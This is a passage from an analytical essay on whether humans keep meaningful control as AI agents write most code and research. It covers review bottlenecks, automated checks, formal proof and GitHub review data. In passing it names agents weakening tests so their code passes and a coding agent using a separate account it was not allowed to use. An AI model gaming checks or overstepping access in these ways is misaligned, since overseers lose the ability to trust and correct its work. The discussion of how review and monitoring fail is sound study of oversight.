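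These advantages don't solve the loss of skill. A week's pause to investigate a failed training run does little for someone who has never debugged one. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on simulators. She thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in. If she was right, a steady fall in interventions like the one at Anthropic is a reason for researchers to practise more.

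### Knowledge and responsibility

Similar questions came up in the debate about weapons that select their own targets. Many governments agreed that people must keep "meaningful human control" over such weapons, but the phrase had no detailed definition. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed two conditions that any system under such control must meet.

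They call one condition tracking. The system has to respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts, so that it would behave differently if those were different. They illustrate a failure with a program that learned to tell photos of wolves from photos of huskies by looking for snow, since most of the wolves in its training photos stood in snow. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A research agent could fail in the same way. Suppose a researcher wants a model that reasons better, and the agent trains it on questions that closely resemble the test. The score would rise whether or not the model's reasoning had improved.

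The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible. If a weapon's programmers know its limits but consider its use the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, nobody meets both requirements. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that such a weapon is outside meaningful human control.

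This account only partly supports the comprehension view. It allows control from a distance, and it accepts that a pilot has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. Someone can understand a system's abilities and effects without reading its code, and it may be enough that she could find out if she had to. A research head who could investigate any experiment might therefore qualify. But being able to investigate means little unless she could do it in the time she has. If she would need three months to understand an experiment and must decide by the evening, she isn't really in a position to understand it.

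Organisations can also give people responsibility without the knowledge or power to fulfil it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such people to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. When an automated system fails, the nearest operator takes the blame, which protects the system's reputation. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, news reports focused on operators who had shut off emergency pumps. This was a mistake, but the control room had no direct display of the cooling water in the steam generator. The operators had to infer its level from another tank, which misled them because it stayed full.

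Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, so the autopilot disconnected, leaving control to pilots who had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft. They pulled the nose up when they needed to push it down. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion, although Airbus already knew the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them.

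Automation has made flying much safer overall, and Elish doesn't argue against it. Operators also don't always get the blame. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, press coverage blamed the computer. Elish writes about blame rather than control, but her cases show that having a named person approve every change is weak evidence of control. American aviation rules make the pilot the final authority over the aircraft, however much of the flying the autopilot does. A company could likewise put a researcher's name on each of the 320 weekly changes in the earlier example. The researcher would be answerable for their errors even if she had never had a realistic chance of catching them.

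### The Cognitive Integrity Threshold

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a Cognitive Integrity Threshold, the least that a person in a particular role must understand about a task to oversee an AI system's work on it. Someone above the threshold can check more than whether an output looks plausible, rebuild the reasoning behind it under time pressure when something fails, and recognise when the work should stop or go to someone more senior. *Position* argues that strength in one of these abilities can't make up for weakness in another, and that a person below the threshold still approves the work but can no longer govern it.

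The standard for understanding the work is lower than being able to do all of it by hand. A software developer doesn't have to memorise the grammar of a programming language, but she should know what the code assumes, what must always remain true while it runs, how it can fail and why it was designed that way. A company could test this by planting a bug and asking her to find it without AI. Lin and colleagues write that a typical sign of failure in software work is that people can fix a problem only by handing it back to an AI system.

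Nobody appears to have measured the threshold. Lin and colleagues illustrate it with a graph in which performance rises and understanding falls as people delegate more, but the curves don't come from data. They report no experiment of their own and leave it to future studies to find out which abilities decline under which kinds of automation. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, point out that Lin and colleagues' framework doesn't specify how a leading AI company should apply it.

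It isn't clear that there is a threshold. Lin and colleagues claim that oversight often collapses abruptly instead of declining steadily. They argue that AI assistance makes up for missing understanding during routine work, so nobody notices the loss until something unusual happens. But this explains only why people would discover the loss suddenly. A researcher's understanding could shrink a little every month without her company noticing until something went wrong. A company can find a threshold and stay above it, but if the decline is gradual, every loss of understanding reduces control, and the company has to decide how much loss it will accept.

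### Approval without comprehension

Bodkin and colleagues give the bluntest version of the comprehension view's central claim, that approving AI-written work without understanding it is "meaningless". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) similarly argues that putting a person in charge of approvals helps only if she can see for herself what the system is doing. This already matters in practice. Bodkin and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that, as of August 2026, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development. On Epoch AI's scale, an AI can "lead" work without anyone understanding it.

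The claim that control requires understanding the work is plausible for someone who approves everything. Suppose agents deliver 100 results and ten are wrong. If she accepts them all, she lets through all ten errors. If she rejects ten at random, she will on average catch one error and throw out nine sound results. In both cases she has the power to decide, but her decisions don't depend on whether the work is good.

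Now suppose she understands none of the code but has a separate team repeat each experiment from scratch, and she rejects any result they can't reproduce. She catches eight of the ten errors. An expert who read all the code might have done no better. Her approval isn't meaningless, so the claim is too strong.

A better version of the argument draws on the idea of tracking. Approval gives a person control to the extent that she would have rejected the work if it had been wrong in a way that mattered, and accepted it if it had been sound. She can meet this standard by understanding the work or by using a reliable check, but somebody has to know what the check can detect. If a second team repeats an experiment with the same test questions, and those questions had leaked into the training data, it will get the same false result. To foresee this, someone must know where the training data came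 from and how the test works. The approver may not need this knowledge herself, but she needs good reason to think that somebody has it and has used it.

Someone who can only approve or reject a project she doesn't understand can still stop it, which is valuable if the project is dangerous, but she can't easily repair it. She can ask the agent to try again, but unless she knows what went wrong, she can't tell whether the next version has fixed the problem or hidden it. She may also hesitate to stop the project if, for example, that would delay a new model by a month.

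People need to understand the work to choose the checks, deal with failures that nobody planned for, and correct the work instead of just halting it, though they don't need to understand it for every approval.

### How much understanding, of what, and by whom

Control can't require complete understanding, and hardly anyone says it does. Nobody fully understands a large codebase, even when people wrote every line, and nobody can fully explain why a neural network gives the answers it does. Bodkin and colleagues want independent examiners to question research teams about their work. Under their proposal, teams should thoroughly understand the design, what the software does and the process they followed, and be familiar with the key findings and the analysis behind them. They don't have to explain the inner workings of a model any better than the rest of the industry can.

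This division answers the point about neural networks. A researcher may not know why a trained model prefers one answer to another, but she can still know what data went into it, what the test measures and what she compared it with. Those facts about the experiment determine whether its conclusion is justified. The idea that findings should need less depth of understanding than software is more doubtful. A subtle mistake in the analysis can do as much harm as a bug, and a team with only a general grasp of its results might miss it.

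The same reasoning explains why researchers can rely on a software library they have never read. Thousands of other people use the library and report its faults. Code that an agent wrote last night for one experiment hasn't been tested in this way. Researchers therefore most need to understand whatever is new, specific to the experiment and able to change its conclusion. In the earlier example of removing duplicates from training data, the researcher has to know what the script counted as a duplicate, but not how it sorts its files.

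A researcher needs to understand the work without AI help, even though she will have that help on the job. Lin and colleagues don't object to tools, but they want to know whether a person can still reason when assistance is missing, late or in dispute. Disputed assistance matters most in AI research. If she is checking whether an agent has made a mistake or misrepresented its work, the agent's own explanation is part of what she needs to check. A second agent may help, but if the two disagree and she understands nothing of the matter, she has no basis for choosing between them.

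The understanding can also be spread across a team. Naur wrote about teams that hold a program's theory, and Bodkin and colleagues require only that each important aspect of the work has at least one responsible person who can explain it. No single person could explain everything about a modern training run, so nearly all of today's research would fail a stricter requirement.

But someone also has to understand how the parts of a project affect each other. Suppose one engineer knows that the data filter discards very long documents, and another knows that the test consists mostly of questions about long documents. If neither tells the other, the team may conclude that a new training method makes models worse at reading, when the actual problem is that the model saw no long documents in training. Willison (2026) quotes Margaret-Anne Storey's account of coaching a student team that could no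 longer make simple changes because nobody could explain how the parts of its system were supposed to work together. And if only one person understands each part, the team can lose that knowledge when a single person resigns.

Control also depends on how a team divides knowledge and responsibility. A junior engineer may know that a test is flawed while the director who approves the result doesn't, so the engineer's knowledge has no influence on the decision. The team's understanding gives the director control only if the engineer can reach her before she decides and she knows enough to see why the warning matters.

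All of this takes time and could slow research considerably. Bainbridge noted that if people must follow a computer's decisions, the computer has to make them at a rate people can follow, even when that makes the process less efficient. The ten researchers in the earlier example could close their oversight gap by spending all 120 available hours on review and accepting no more than 240 changes a week. They would give up a quarter of what their agents can produce and the 60 hours a week they now spend on new experiments.

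## The case that automated checks can replace reading

The ten researchers in that example could instead keep all 320 weekly changes if automated checks could show that the code deserves trust. Supporters of this approach want to build such checks, and they accept that people won't read most of what agents write.

Osmani (2026), in *The Code Nobody Reads*, argues that people don't need to read every line as long as each change gets some kind of review and a person owns the decision to ship it. Two years earlier he had advised reviewing all AI-generated code. He helps build a tool that writes code and admits he isn't neutral. He expects every industry to stop reading most of its code once it has another good reason to trust it. How soon that happens will depend on how hard it is to check work nobody has read, and how hard it is to undo a failure that the checks miss. Both are easy for a chart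 on an internal web page. The data behind a three-month training run may also be easy to check, but a missed mistake could waste the three months.

Osmani says that at Anthropic, nearly every change gets an automated review, and a person approves what merges and decides how closely to look. Being responsible for a merge in this way can mean a lot or very little. Osmani mentions an engineer, two weeks into a job at a big company, who described spending the day pressing enter on code nobody reads. That engineer was presumably still formally responsible for those decisions. Osmani thinks this happens when a company gives up reading code before it has built anything to replace reading.

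### Steering by intent and stepping in by exception

Rentier Digital's *What Is Your AI Maturity Level?*, a software blog post, summarises five steps of AI adoption that Boris Cherny, who built Claude Code, described in July 2026. At step 0, developers don't use AI on anything important. At step 1, a developer works beside one agent and makes every decision. At step 2, she runs five to ten agents at once. At step 3, agents review each other's work and merge routine changes, and she handles the exceptions. At step 4, she gives more than a thousand agents goals and looks at outcomes instead of code. Each step also adds restrictions and automatic checks.

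Cherny already works at something like step 4. Fortune (2026) reported that he said in a talk that he had managed a few hundred agents that morning and has tens of thousands on some days. He added that another Claude writes the prompts in most Claude Code sessions. Willison (2026) notes in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* that Claude Tag, a version of Claude that works inside the chat program Slack, lands 65% of the team's product engineering pull requests.

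People still review some of the work. Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* (2026) reports that on the Claude Code team, Claude handles style, tests and most bug-catching, while lawyers judge legal risk and specialists review security-sensitive code. Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook*, a guide for other companies, recommends several layers of AI review and reserves human review for regulated and critical code.

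Stepping in by exception works only if something flags the exception. The Rentier Digital blogger ran several websites whose Google Search Console accounts had to stay completely separate, but never wrote that rule down because it seemed obvious. Claude Code found a more efficient way to finish a task by going through a different account. The change worked, no check failed, and the blogger thinks any code reviewer would have approved it. So reading the code would have helped only if the reader knew the rule. The blogger's remedy is to write such rules where the agent will read them, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

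### Tests

A test runs a piece of code on a known case and compares the result with the right answer. Tests are good at catching changes that break working code, and they check the thousandth change of the week as thoroughly as the first. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, Osmani wants agents to supply passing tests as evidence that a job is done, along with evidence such as screenshots and the steps that reproduce a bug.

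CNCF (2026), a foundation for open-source software, published one developer's account of building a program called KubeStellar Console with agents. The first attempt went so badly that the developer scrapped the approach. In the developer's experience, following the usual advice to let agents run longer and correct themselves tends to make things worse. Measuring more helped, and four months in, the project was in better shape, with 63 automated workflows and 32 nightly test suites. This is one project with nothing to compare it to, and reports from elsewhere are mixed. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter, describes companies with healthy engineering systems that now have 50% fewer incidents, and dysfunctional companies whose problems AI has accelerated.

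Tests miss whatever nobody thought to test. In the earlier example of removing duplicates from training data, an obvious test checks that two identical passages become one. It would pass even if the script also deleted every article that quoted the same paragraph of a famous speech. A programmer writing the script by hand might have noticed the problem. Three Dots Labs, a programming site, points out that people who have an agent write the code miss the edge cases they would have found while writing it themselves. They may therefore have a poorer list of things to test when they depend on that list most.

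Agents can also weaken a test so that their code passes. Gillen, in *Albertson's Agentic Leverage Curve*, lists this as the typical failure when people direct agents through specifications and tests. A company can forbid agents to edit the tests, or have a person read every edit to them. Either rule still leaves some reading to do, though far less than before.

Defenders of automated checks can reasonably reply that nobody has to miss the same case twice. *Every layer of review makes you 10x slower* (2026) quotes a passage arguing that a human reviewer's real job is to make each class of review comment unnecessary in future. If a researcher discovers that test questions have leaked into the training data, she can write a program that compares the two before every run, and nobody has to look for that leak by hand again. But somebody has to discover the first leak. Angry users often expose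 faults in a product, but a leak in research may just look like a good result.

### Review by a second AI

The best public data on AI reviewers comes from Anthropic, where a Claude reviewer checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they merge. Osmani reports that engineers mark less than 1% of its findings as incorrect, and that the share of pull requests with substantive review comments has risen from 16% to 54% since the reviewer was introduced. If only 16% drew a substantive comment before, human review was often fairly light, and an AI reviewer only has to do better than that.

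Anthropic ran the automated reviewer over past changes to its code and found that reviewing every change would have stopped roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot site, before they reached users. That is impressive, because some very good engineers had already missed those bugs. Osmani guesses that people missed them because code that fails in use often looks fine in the list of changed lines.

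But the finding is about adding an AI reviewer to existing checks, and the question here is what happens if people stop reading. Suppose engineers write 100 bugs, human readers catch 90, and the other ten cause incidents. The AI reviewer would have caught about three of those ten. If it replaces the human readers, seven of the ten still get through, plus any of the 90 that it misses. To do no worse than the human readers, it would have to catch at least 87 of those 90. Maybe it would, since the bugs that people catch are probably easier on average. But a study of incidents covers only the bugs people missed, so it can't measure how many of the 90 the AI would catch.

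Anthropic also describes the bugs as mistakes its engineers had missed in code they wrote. The study therefore mainly tests Claude on human errors, although Claude now writes most of the company's new code. All of these bugs caused trouble on a website, so the sample would not include errors that cause no outage, such as comparing a new training method with a badly tuned old one.

An AI reviewer doesn't serve every purpose of human review, either. Osmani cites a 2013 study in which Microsoft researchers asked developers why they reviewed code. Finding defects was the top answer, but only 14% of the 570 review comments the researchers classified were about defects. The rest taught colleagues something, passed on context, suggested better approaches or kept up the team's habits. An AI can write comments like these too, but people learn from them only if they read them.

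### Staged release and rollback

Some failures appear only when people use the software. In a staged release, a company gives a new version to perhaps 1% of users, watches for crashes and complaints, and then either releases it more widely or restores the old version. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers. CrowdStrike's own analysis, discussed in Surfing Complexity's *CrowdStrike*, called for wider testing and staged releases of such updates. The Claude Code team does an informal version of this. Wolff says in *Engineering at AI Speed* that staff use the product themselves and the team quickly "unships" features that turn out badly.

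This check finds common failures quickly but rare ones slowly. If a company has 100,000 users and a bug affects one in 5,000, there is about an 82% chance that none of the first 1,000 users will run into it. After the full release, about 20 people will. Rollback also can't reverse every kind of harm. If a bug exposes customers' private code and strangers copy it, restoring the old version of the software doesn't get that code back. In *move fast & break nothing*, an older talk about the code-hosting site GitHub, Holman explains that releasing small changes hundreds of times a day is safer overall, but that some things must never break, including billing, changes to stored data, and the permissions that keep customers' code private.

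AI researchers can do something similar to a staged release by trying a change on a small model before a large one. This catches many problems, but some results hold only for small models, as Anthropic found with its agents' work on weak supervisors. A research finding is also harder to roll back than a feature. If a false result in March persuades three other teams to change their plans, someone has to trace and redo their work too, and by June the teams may have forgotten where the idea came from.

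### Formal proof

A formal proof can establish more than any of these checks, and AI mathematics is the clearest example of trusting work without reading it. AI systems can write proofs in Lean, a language for mathematics that a computer can check. A fairly small program within Lean does the checking, and it accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic and the proof's declared assumptions. The proof may be a hundred thousand lines long, and no mathematician may ever read it, but Lean will reject it if even one step is wrong, whether a person or an AI wrote it and even if the author was careless or dishonest.

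But someone still has to read the statement that the proof establishes. For example, consider the question of whether an odd number can be perfect. A perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 equals 1 + 2 + 3. Suppose a person or agent translating this into Lean forgets the word "smaller", so that the sum includes the number itself. The divisors of 6 then add up to 12, and the divisors of any number above 1 add up to more than the number. No number above 1 is perfect under this definition, so an agent can prove in a few lines that no odd number above 1 is. Lean will accept the proof because the proof is correct, but the original question remains unanswered.

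A mathematician can catch this by reading the statement and the definitions it relies on, and by trying them on a few cases such as 6. The statement and definitions are usually far shorter than the proof, and her expertise counts most in reading them.

Engineers can also prove things about programs, but these proofs have the same gap. A program that returns an empty list every time can be proven to always return a list in order, so a proof that a sorting program works also has to show that the output contains exactly the items that went in. Those two conditions are enough for sorting, but nobody could write down everything that people want from a website or a training system, so engineers mostly save proofs for small parts where a mistake would be very serious.

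No tool can check an experiment's conclusion the way Lean checks a proof. A researcher might believe that a new training method improves reasoning because the trained model scores higher on 500 test questions. A formal proof could show that her program adds up the scores correctly, and another automated check could show that none of the questions appears word for word in the training data. But no program can certify that the questions measure reasoning, or that the model would also do better on the problems she cares about. The score in the weak-supervision project had the same limit, even though it was precise.

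Mathematicians also tend to reuse their definitions. Once enough of them have examined the formal definition of a prime number, every later proof can rely on it. An AI researcher often invents a new measurement for each new question, and has to check that each one measures the right thing. Some AI research is closer to mathematics. When Anthropic asks a model to speed up training code without failing the correctness checks, the measure is almost the same as the goal, so nobody needs to read much of the code.

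### Checks that fail together

People often worry that an AI reviewer may share the author's blind spots. If Claude overlooks a problem while writing code, it may well overlook it again while reviewing. Suppose each reviewer misses two thirds of serious bugs. If the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, two of them together will miss about 44%, and it would take eight to bring the figure below 5%. But if all eight overlook exactly the same bugs, they will still miss two thirds.

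One reply is to use models from different companies to write and to review. This probably helps, though the models learn from much of the same public code and may pick up the same bad habits. Another is to give the reviewer something the author didn't have, such as the output from running the code on unusual inputs. Human colleagues also share blind spots, particularly if they trained in the same laboratory. A company can measure the problem by planting known bugs in its agents' code and counting how many the reviewer finds, though the result would depend on which bugs people thought to plant.

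Requirements that nobody thought to specify are a harder problem, because they affect every check at once. If an agent misunderstands what the researcher wanted, it may write the wrong code, tests that confirm the wrong code, and a description that leads a second AI to approve both. Four passed checks are then only one piece of evidence, because they all rest on the same misunderstanding. Supporters of automated checks can reply that human readers miss things too, and that a team can write down more of what it wants than it used to. The Anthropic playbook suggests that an agent first write a plan, including the tests that will prove the work is done, and that an engineer question and correct the plan before the agent writes any code. The engineer then reads one page instead of a thousand lines, when a misunderstanding is easiest to fix.

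A manager who steps in only when something is flagged may still not hear about later problems. *Common reverberations of introducing AI* (Allspaw, 2026) describes a pattern that two safety researchers, David Woods and Sidney Dekker, identified in workplaces that adopt powerful but opaque technology. People find workarounds for the new complications so that they can meet higher expectations. The workarounds hide the complications from everyone else, so from a distance the system seems to run smoothly until something unanticipated happens, which others then blame on human error. Allspaw applies this pattern to AI coding through plausible scenarios he constructed, not cases he observed, but they suggest how the manager could miss a problem. If an engineer quietly reruns a test every morning until it passes, the manager sees only the pass.

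### Code that nobody is meant to read

Nir Shavit, a computer scientist at MIT, thinks people will soon be unable to read AI-written code. In his essay *Farewell to human readable code* (MIT CSAIL, 2026), he argues that such code looks familiar only because models learned from code that people wrote. Chess and Go programs also began by imitating people, but after training by playing against themselves, they made moves that even grandmasters struggle to explain. Shavit expects models trained to optimise code, not just imitate it, to drop human habits of clarity in the same way.

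Programs would then become what he calls "algorithmic objects". People could test how such an object behaves, much as physicists study nature, but looking inside it would take great effort and might not teach them much. Trusted AI tools would establish whether the code is correct and safe. Nobody would need comments or tidy names, because the AI that wrote the code could always analyse or change it later.

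Shavit may be right about where optimisation leads, but chess is a special case because nobody has to maintain a chess move and the rules settle who won. A company that trains a coding model can reward code that people can follow, and it has reasons to. Three Dots Labs argues that readable code still matters because the person who must answer for it is now the slowest part of the process. Anthropic counts code as good only if another engineer can understand it and build on it, and many of its staff think Claude now writes such code about as well as people do. Still, if unreadable code made training runs 20% cheaper, a company that insisted on readable code would give up a large saving.

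Shavit is less convincing on trust. He compares relying on a programmer to farmers who balance a pig against rocks on a scale and then estimate what a rock weighs. He means that people already trust code on the basis of rough estimates, and he is right. But the reliability of an AI tool used to check another AI's unreadable code also has to be estimated. Someone has to test the tool against something she can check independently, such as bugs she planted herself, a formal statement she has read, or how the program behaves in use. This may be enough for most software. But when nobody knows the right answer to an experiment, the program's behavior can't serve as an independent check, because nobody knows whether that behavior is correct.

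Evidence could settle much of the disagreement between the three views of control. If human review can keep pace with what agents produce, companies don't have to give up reading yet. If teams lose their understanding of work they no longer read, they will gradually get worse at choosing checks and repairing what the checks miss, even if the checks are good today. If people can reliably judge a research result without following how agents produced it, the delegation view is right about most of what matters.

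## Whether human review keeps pace with AI output

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and Claude Code depends on it. In May 2026, its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude agents to rewrite it in another programming language, Rust, in 11 days. He was the only engineer on the job and supervised up to 64 agents at a time. The old version had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) reports that the merged change added 1,009,272 lines and that the new version had about 780,000 lines by July.

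Published reading speeds give a rough idea of how long a full review would have taken. *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) analysed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, and recommended reading at most 200 lines an hour. At that speed, reviewers found more than half of the defects. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, which summarises 2,500 reviews at Cisco, allows 400 to 500 lines an hour. It concludes that above 1,000 lines an hour, the reviewer probably isn't looking at the code at all.

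| Code to read in 11 days | Hours a day at 200 lines an hour | At 500 lines an hour | At 1,000 lines an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 535,496 lines (old version) | 243 | 97 | 49 |
| 780,000 lines (new version in July) | 355 | 142 | 71 |
| 1,009,272 lines (merged change) | 459 | 184 | 92 |

Reading the merged change carefully would have taken 459 hours a day, or 57 people reading for eight hours each. Sumner would have had to read about three lines a second to get through it alone in eight-hour days.

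These speeds are only rough guides, but no plausible correction would bring 459 hours down to eight. Kemerer and Paulk's data came from programmers who reviewed their own programs, and someone new to the code would probably need longer. At Cisco, fast reviews found fewer defects per line, perhaps partly because people read faster when the code has few defects. A line-by-line translation is easier to check than new code, because a reader can compare it with the original.

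Sumner read a lot of the code himself, side by side with the old version. For the rest, he checked that separate Claude reviewers were catching the differences between the two versions, and he relied on Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks. The port is known to have broken 19 things that used to work, and the team has fixed them all. Claude Code has run on the new version since June, and Sumner, who works at Anthropic, says barely anyone noticed.

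More reading might not have caught many of those 19 mistakes, because most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a line, which looked the same in both languages, checked that a step had worked and also carried out the step. The old language ran the line in every version of the program, but the new one deletes such checks from the version that users get, so the step disappeared too.

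A project can apparently succeed without full human review, but porting a program is unusually well suited to this because the old program defines what the new one should do. An experiment on a new training method has no older version that already gives the right answer.

The review load is less extreme for everyday work, but it is still a problem. Suppose an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024, and a colleague could read them carefully in half an hour. If she now merges 8 times as much, as the typical engineer at Anthropic does, that review would take four hours, or half the working day. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

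A company could accept the review bottleneck as a safeguard and merge only code that people have read, or it could hire more reviewers. But the easiest response is to still require someone to approve each change and let that person read less of it.

### What happened to review on GitHub

Bodkin and colleagues measured how review has changed in public AI projects, using pull requests from 224 organisations on GitHub. The data cover 2,135 codebases and between 54,000 and 162,000 merged changes a quarter. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before people commonly used coding agents, with the period from October 2025 to June 2026.

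Among 337 regular contributors, the median amount of code submitted rose 183%, from about 6,300 lines a quarter in early 2024 to about 17,700 in the second quarter of 2026. The increase was 202% for contributors with detected AI use and 132% for those without.

Bodkin and colleagues could detect AI use only if it left a trace, such as a tool's signature in the record of a change or a pull request from an agent's own account. By the second quarter of 2026, they found traces in 17% of pull requests. Some tools leave no trace by default, so the real share is probably higher, and many of the changes without detected AI use may also contain AI-written code.

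| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged changes that a person reviewed | 77% | 79% | 71% |
| Comments per 1,000 lines | 4.0 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Average lines per reviewed change | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Comments per reviewed change | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

The table leaves out accounts that submit very large numbers of changes, and its last two rows are calculated from the study's monthly totals. A change counts as reviewed if at least one person other than its author submitted a formal review within eight weeks. People still reviewed about 80% of changes without detected AI use, a similar share to 2024. But by June 2026, comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of the early-2024 rate for AI-assisted changes and to 46% for the others.

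Most of that fall comes from changes getting longer. Reviewers left only about a quarter fewer comments on each change they reviewed, but the average AI-assisted change was more than twice as long as the average change in early 2024. Overall, reviewers wrote about twice as many comments a month on nearly five times as many lines. You would expect this pattern if reviewers have a fairly fixed amount of attention for each change, however long it is.

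Less worrying explanations are also possible. The line counts include files that other software generated, which nobody needs to read closely. AI reviewers may also raise problems first, leaving people less to say, and the study doesn't count comments from bots. A person can read a change carefully and have no objection, and only 20–26% of these changes drew any comment on a specific line. Comments still have some value as a measure of review. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 2014 study of three open-source projects in which participation in review predicted the number of defects found after release.

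The timing also makes it hard to attribute the whole decline to agents. Among changes without detected AI use, the comment rate had already fallen from 4.0 to 2.9, about half of the total fall, by October 2025, when only about 3% of pull requests showed traces of AI. Either much of the AI use went undetected, or something else was already reducing review.

Review was weakest for 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 pull requests in at least one quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024, fewer than 30% from February 2026, and 20% in June. The accounts' share of all merged changes grew from about 5% to 15% over the same period. Bodkin and colleagues selected these accounts by volume alone, so some may submit mostly routine updates. Newer projects also explain much of the drop. In projects active in every quarter of the study, people still reviewed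 44% of these accounts' changes in June.

AI-assisted changes were usually reviewed less often than other changes, with a median gap of about 8 percentage points. The gap disappears when projects are weighted by their number of core contributors instead of their number of changes. With that weighting, the share of changes reviewed in June 2026 was 78% for both groups. A few projects with small teams and a great many AI-assisted changes could produce this pattern. If so, most contributors work on projects that review AI-assisted code as often as other code, while a large amount of unreviewed code accumulates in a few small-team projects.

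None of these projects is the internal codebase of a leading AI company, where the code, deadlines and reviewers may be different. The public evidence from inside those companies is mostly remarks by individuals. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code anymore. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, wrote that people were still reading the code as recently as one or one and a half model generations ago.

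### How reviewers stop reading

Review can become less thorough without anyone deciding to stop reading the code. Suppose a reviewer received five changes a day in 2024, and one in 20 contained a serious mistake, so one reached her every four working days on average. She now receives 40 changes a day, and one in 100 contains a serious mistake. Each change is a fifth as likely to be seriously wrong, but a serious mistake now reaches her every two and a half working days, and she has to find it among about 100 changes instead of 20.

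If 99% of the AI's changes are correct, a reviewer who approves everything after a glance is right 99% of the time. She gets little warning that she has become less careful, because a mistake she misses may not surface for months, and someone would then have to trace it back to her review. As Bainbridge pointed out, even motivated people can't watch closely for long when almost nothing happens.

Agents also remove some of the clues that reviewers use to decide where to look. A colleague who was out of her depth might once have left clumsy names, odd formatting or an apologetic description, but an agent's code tends to be tidy whether it is right or wrong. Sumner gives an example from the Bun port. The new code handed memory to another component, then released it while that component was still using it. The code passed the compiler's checks and looked plausible. A second Claude, given only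 the changed code and told to assume it was wrong, caught the mistake.

Reviewers also face pressure to approve changes. A colleague is waiting and will be grateful for a two-minute review, while everyone can see the delay if it takes an hour. The harm from a missed mistake comes later and often falls on somebody else.

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept what an automated system suggests even when it is wrong. Bodkin and colleagues cite experiments by Mosier and co-authors (1996) in which people who saw themselves as accountable for their decisions did more to verify the system's output and showed less automation bias. This suggests that a company can improve review by making reviewers answer for what they approve. But the people in the experiments who did better felt accountable, and putting a reviewer's name on a change doesn't guarantee that the reviewer will feel that way.

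### Experiments on reviewing AI-written code

Recent experiments have not found that people review code less carefully when they know AI wrote it. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) asked 32 software practitioners to review four short Python files while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. People had written all of the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated and varied which ones between participants. Participants looked at a passage for longer when it carried the label, up to 60% longer for more complex code. The researchers used the length of the jumps between the points participants looked at as a measure of thoroughness, and it stayed about the same.

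Longer looks don't necessarily catch more bugs. The researchers had planted faults in the files but didn't measure whether participants found them.

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment by Singh and co-authors that did measure whether decisions were correct. In it, 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed code revision. The researchers varied the complexity of the code and whether the revision was labelled as human or AI work. They found no statistically supported effect of the label, but developers accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

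For a company that uses agents, complexity is harder to deal with than a bias towards AI would be, because a manager could counter a bias with a warning label or a training course. Complexity is especially hard to remove if agents produce longer changes, as they seem to on GitHub.

Reviewers report being stricter with AI-written code. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, and 61% said they demand more evidence before approving an AI-written change than a human-written one. If they still had doubts, 44% said they would block an AI-written change, while 19% said they would block a human-written one. More of them also said they would work through critical cases mentally instead of relying on tests when the change was AI-written than when it was human-written.

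The GitHub data show little sign of these good intentions. AI-assisted changes get no more reviews than other changes and fewer comments per line. The survey relies on what people say they do, and people can sincerely hold a strict standard that they have no time to apply. However, Rahman and colleagues also mention an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. Perhaps reviewers spend longer on the AI-written changes they discuss, while many others get no discussion.

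Experiments like these can't show how people review code during ordinary work. Khojah and colleagues' participants had up to ten minutes for a file of about 77 lines and knew that a device was tracking their eyes. Even someone who used all ten minutes would have reviewed about 460 lines an hour, close to the fastest speed the Cisco study recommends. To test fatigue properly, researchers would have to give people dozens of changes a day for several weeks, with only a few serious mistakes among them, and record which mistakes they miss.

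### Whether the design of agents makes oversight worse

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that review fails partly because of how companies design and deploy agents. A user wants the task finished but is also supposed to stop the agent if it does something wrong, and these two roles conflict. The agent keeps asking for permission to continue, and after enough requests the user stops paying attention to what she is approving, which the authors call approval fatigue.

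To check a request properly, a reviewer needs to know the agent's plan, what it has done so far and why it chose this step. That information is scattered through long logs that grow faster than she can read them, so she takes shortcuts. Mitchell and her co-authors cite research on experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The reviewer also sees the agent's answer before forming her own view, which makes her more likely to agree with it.

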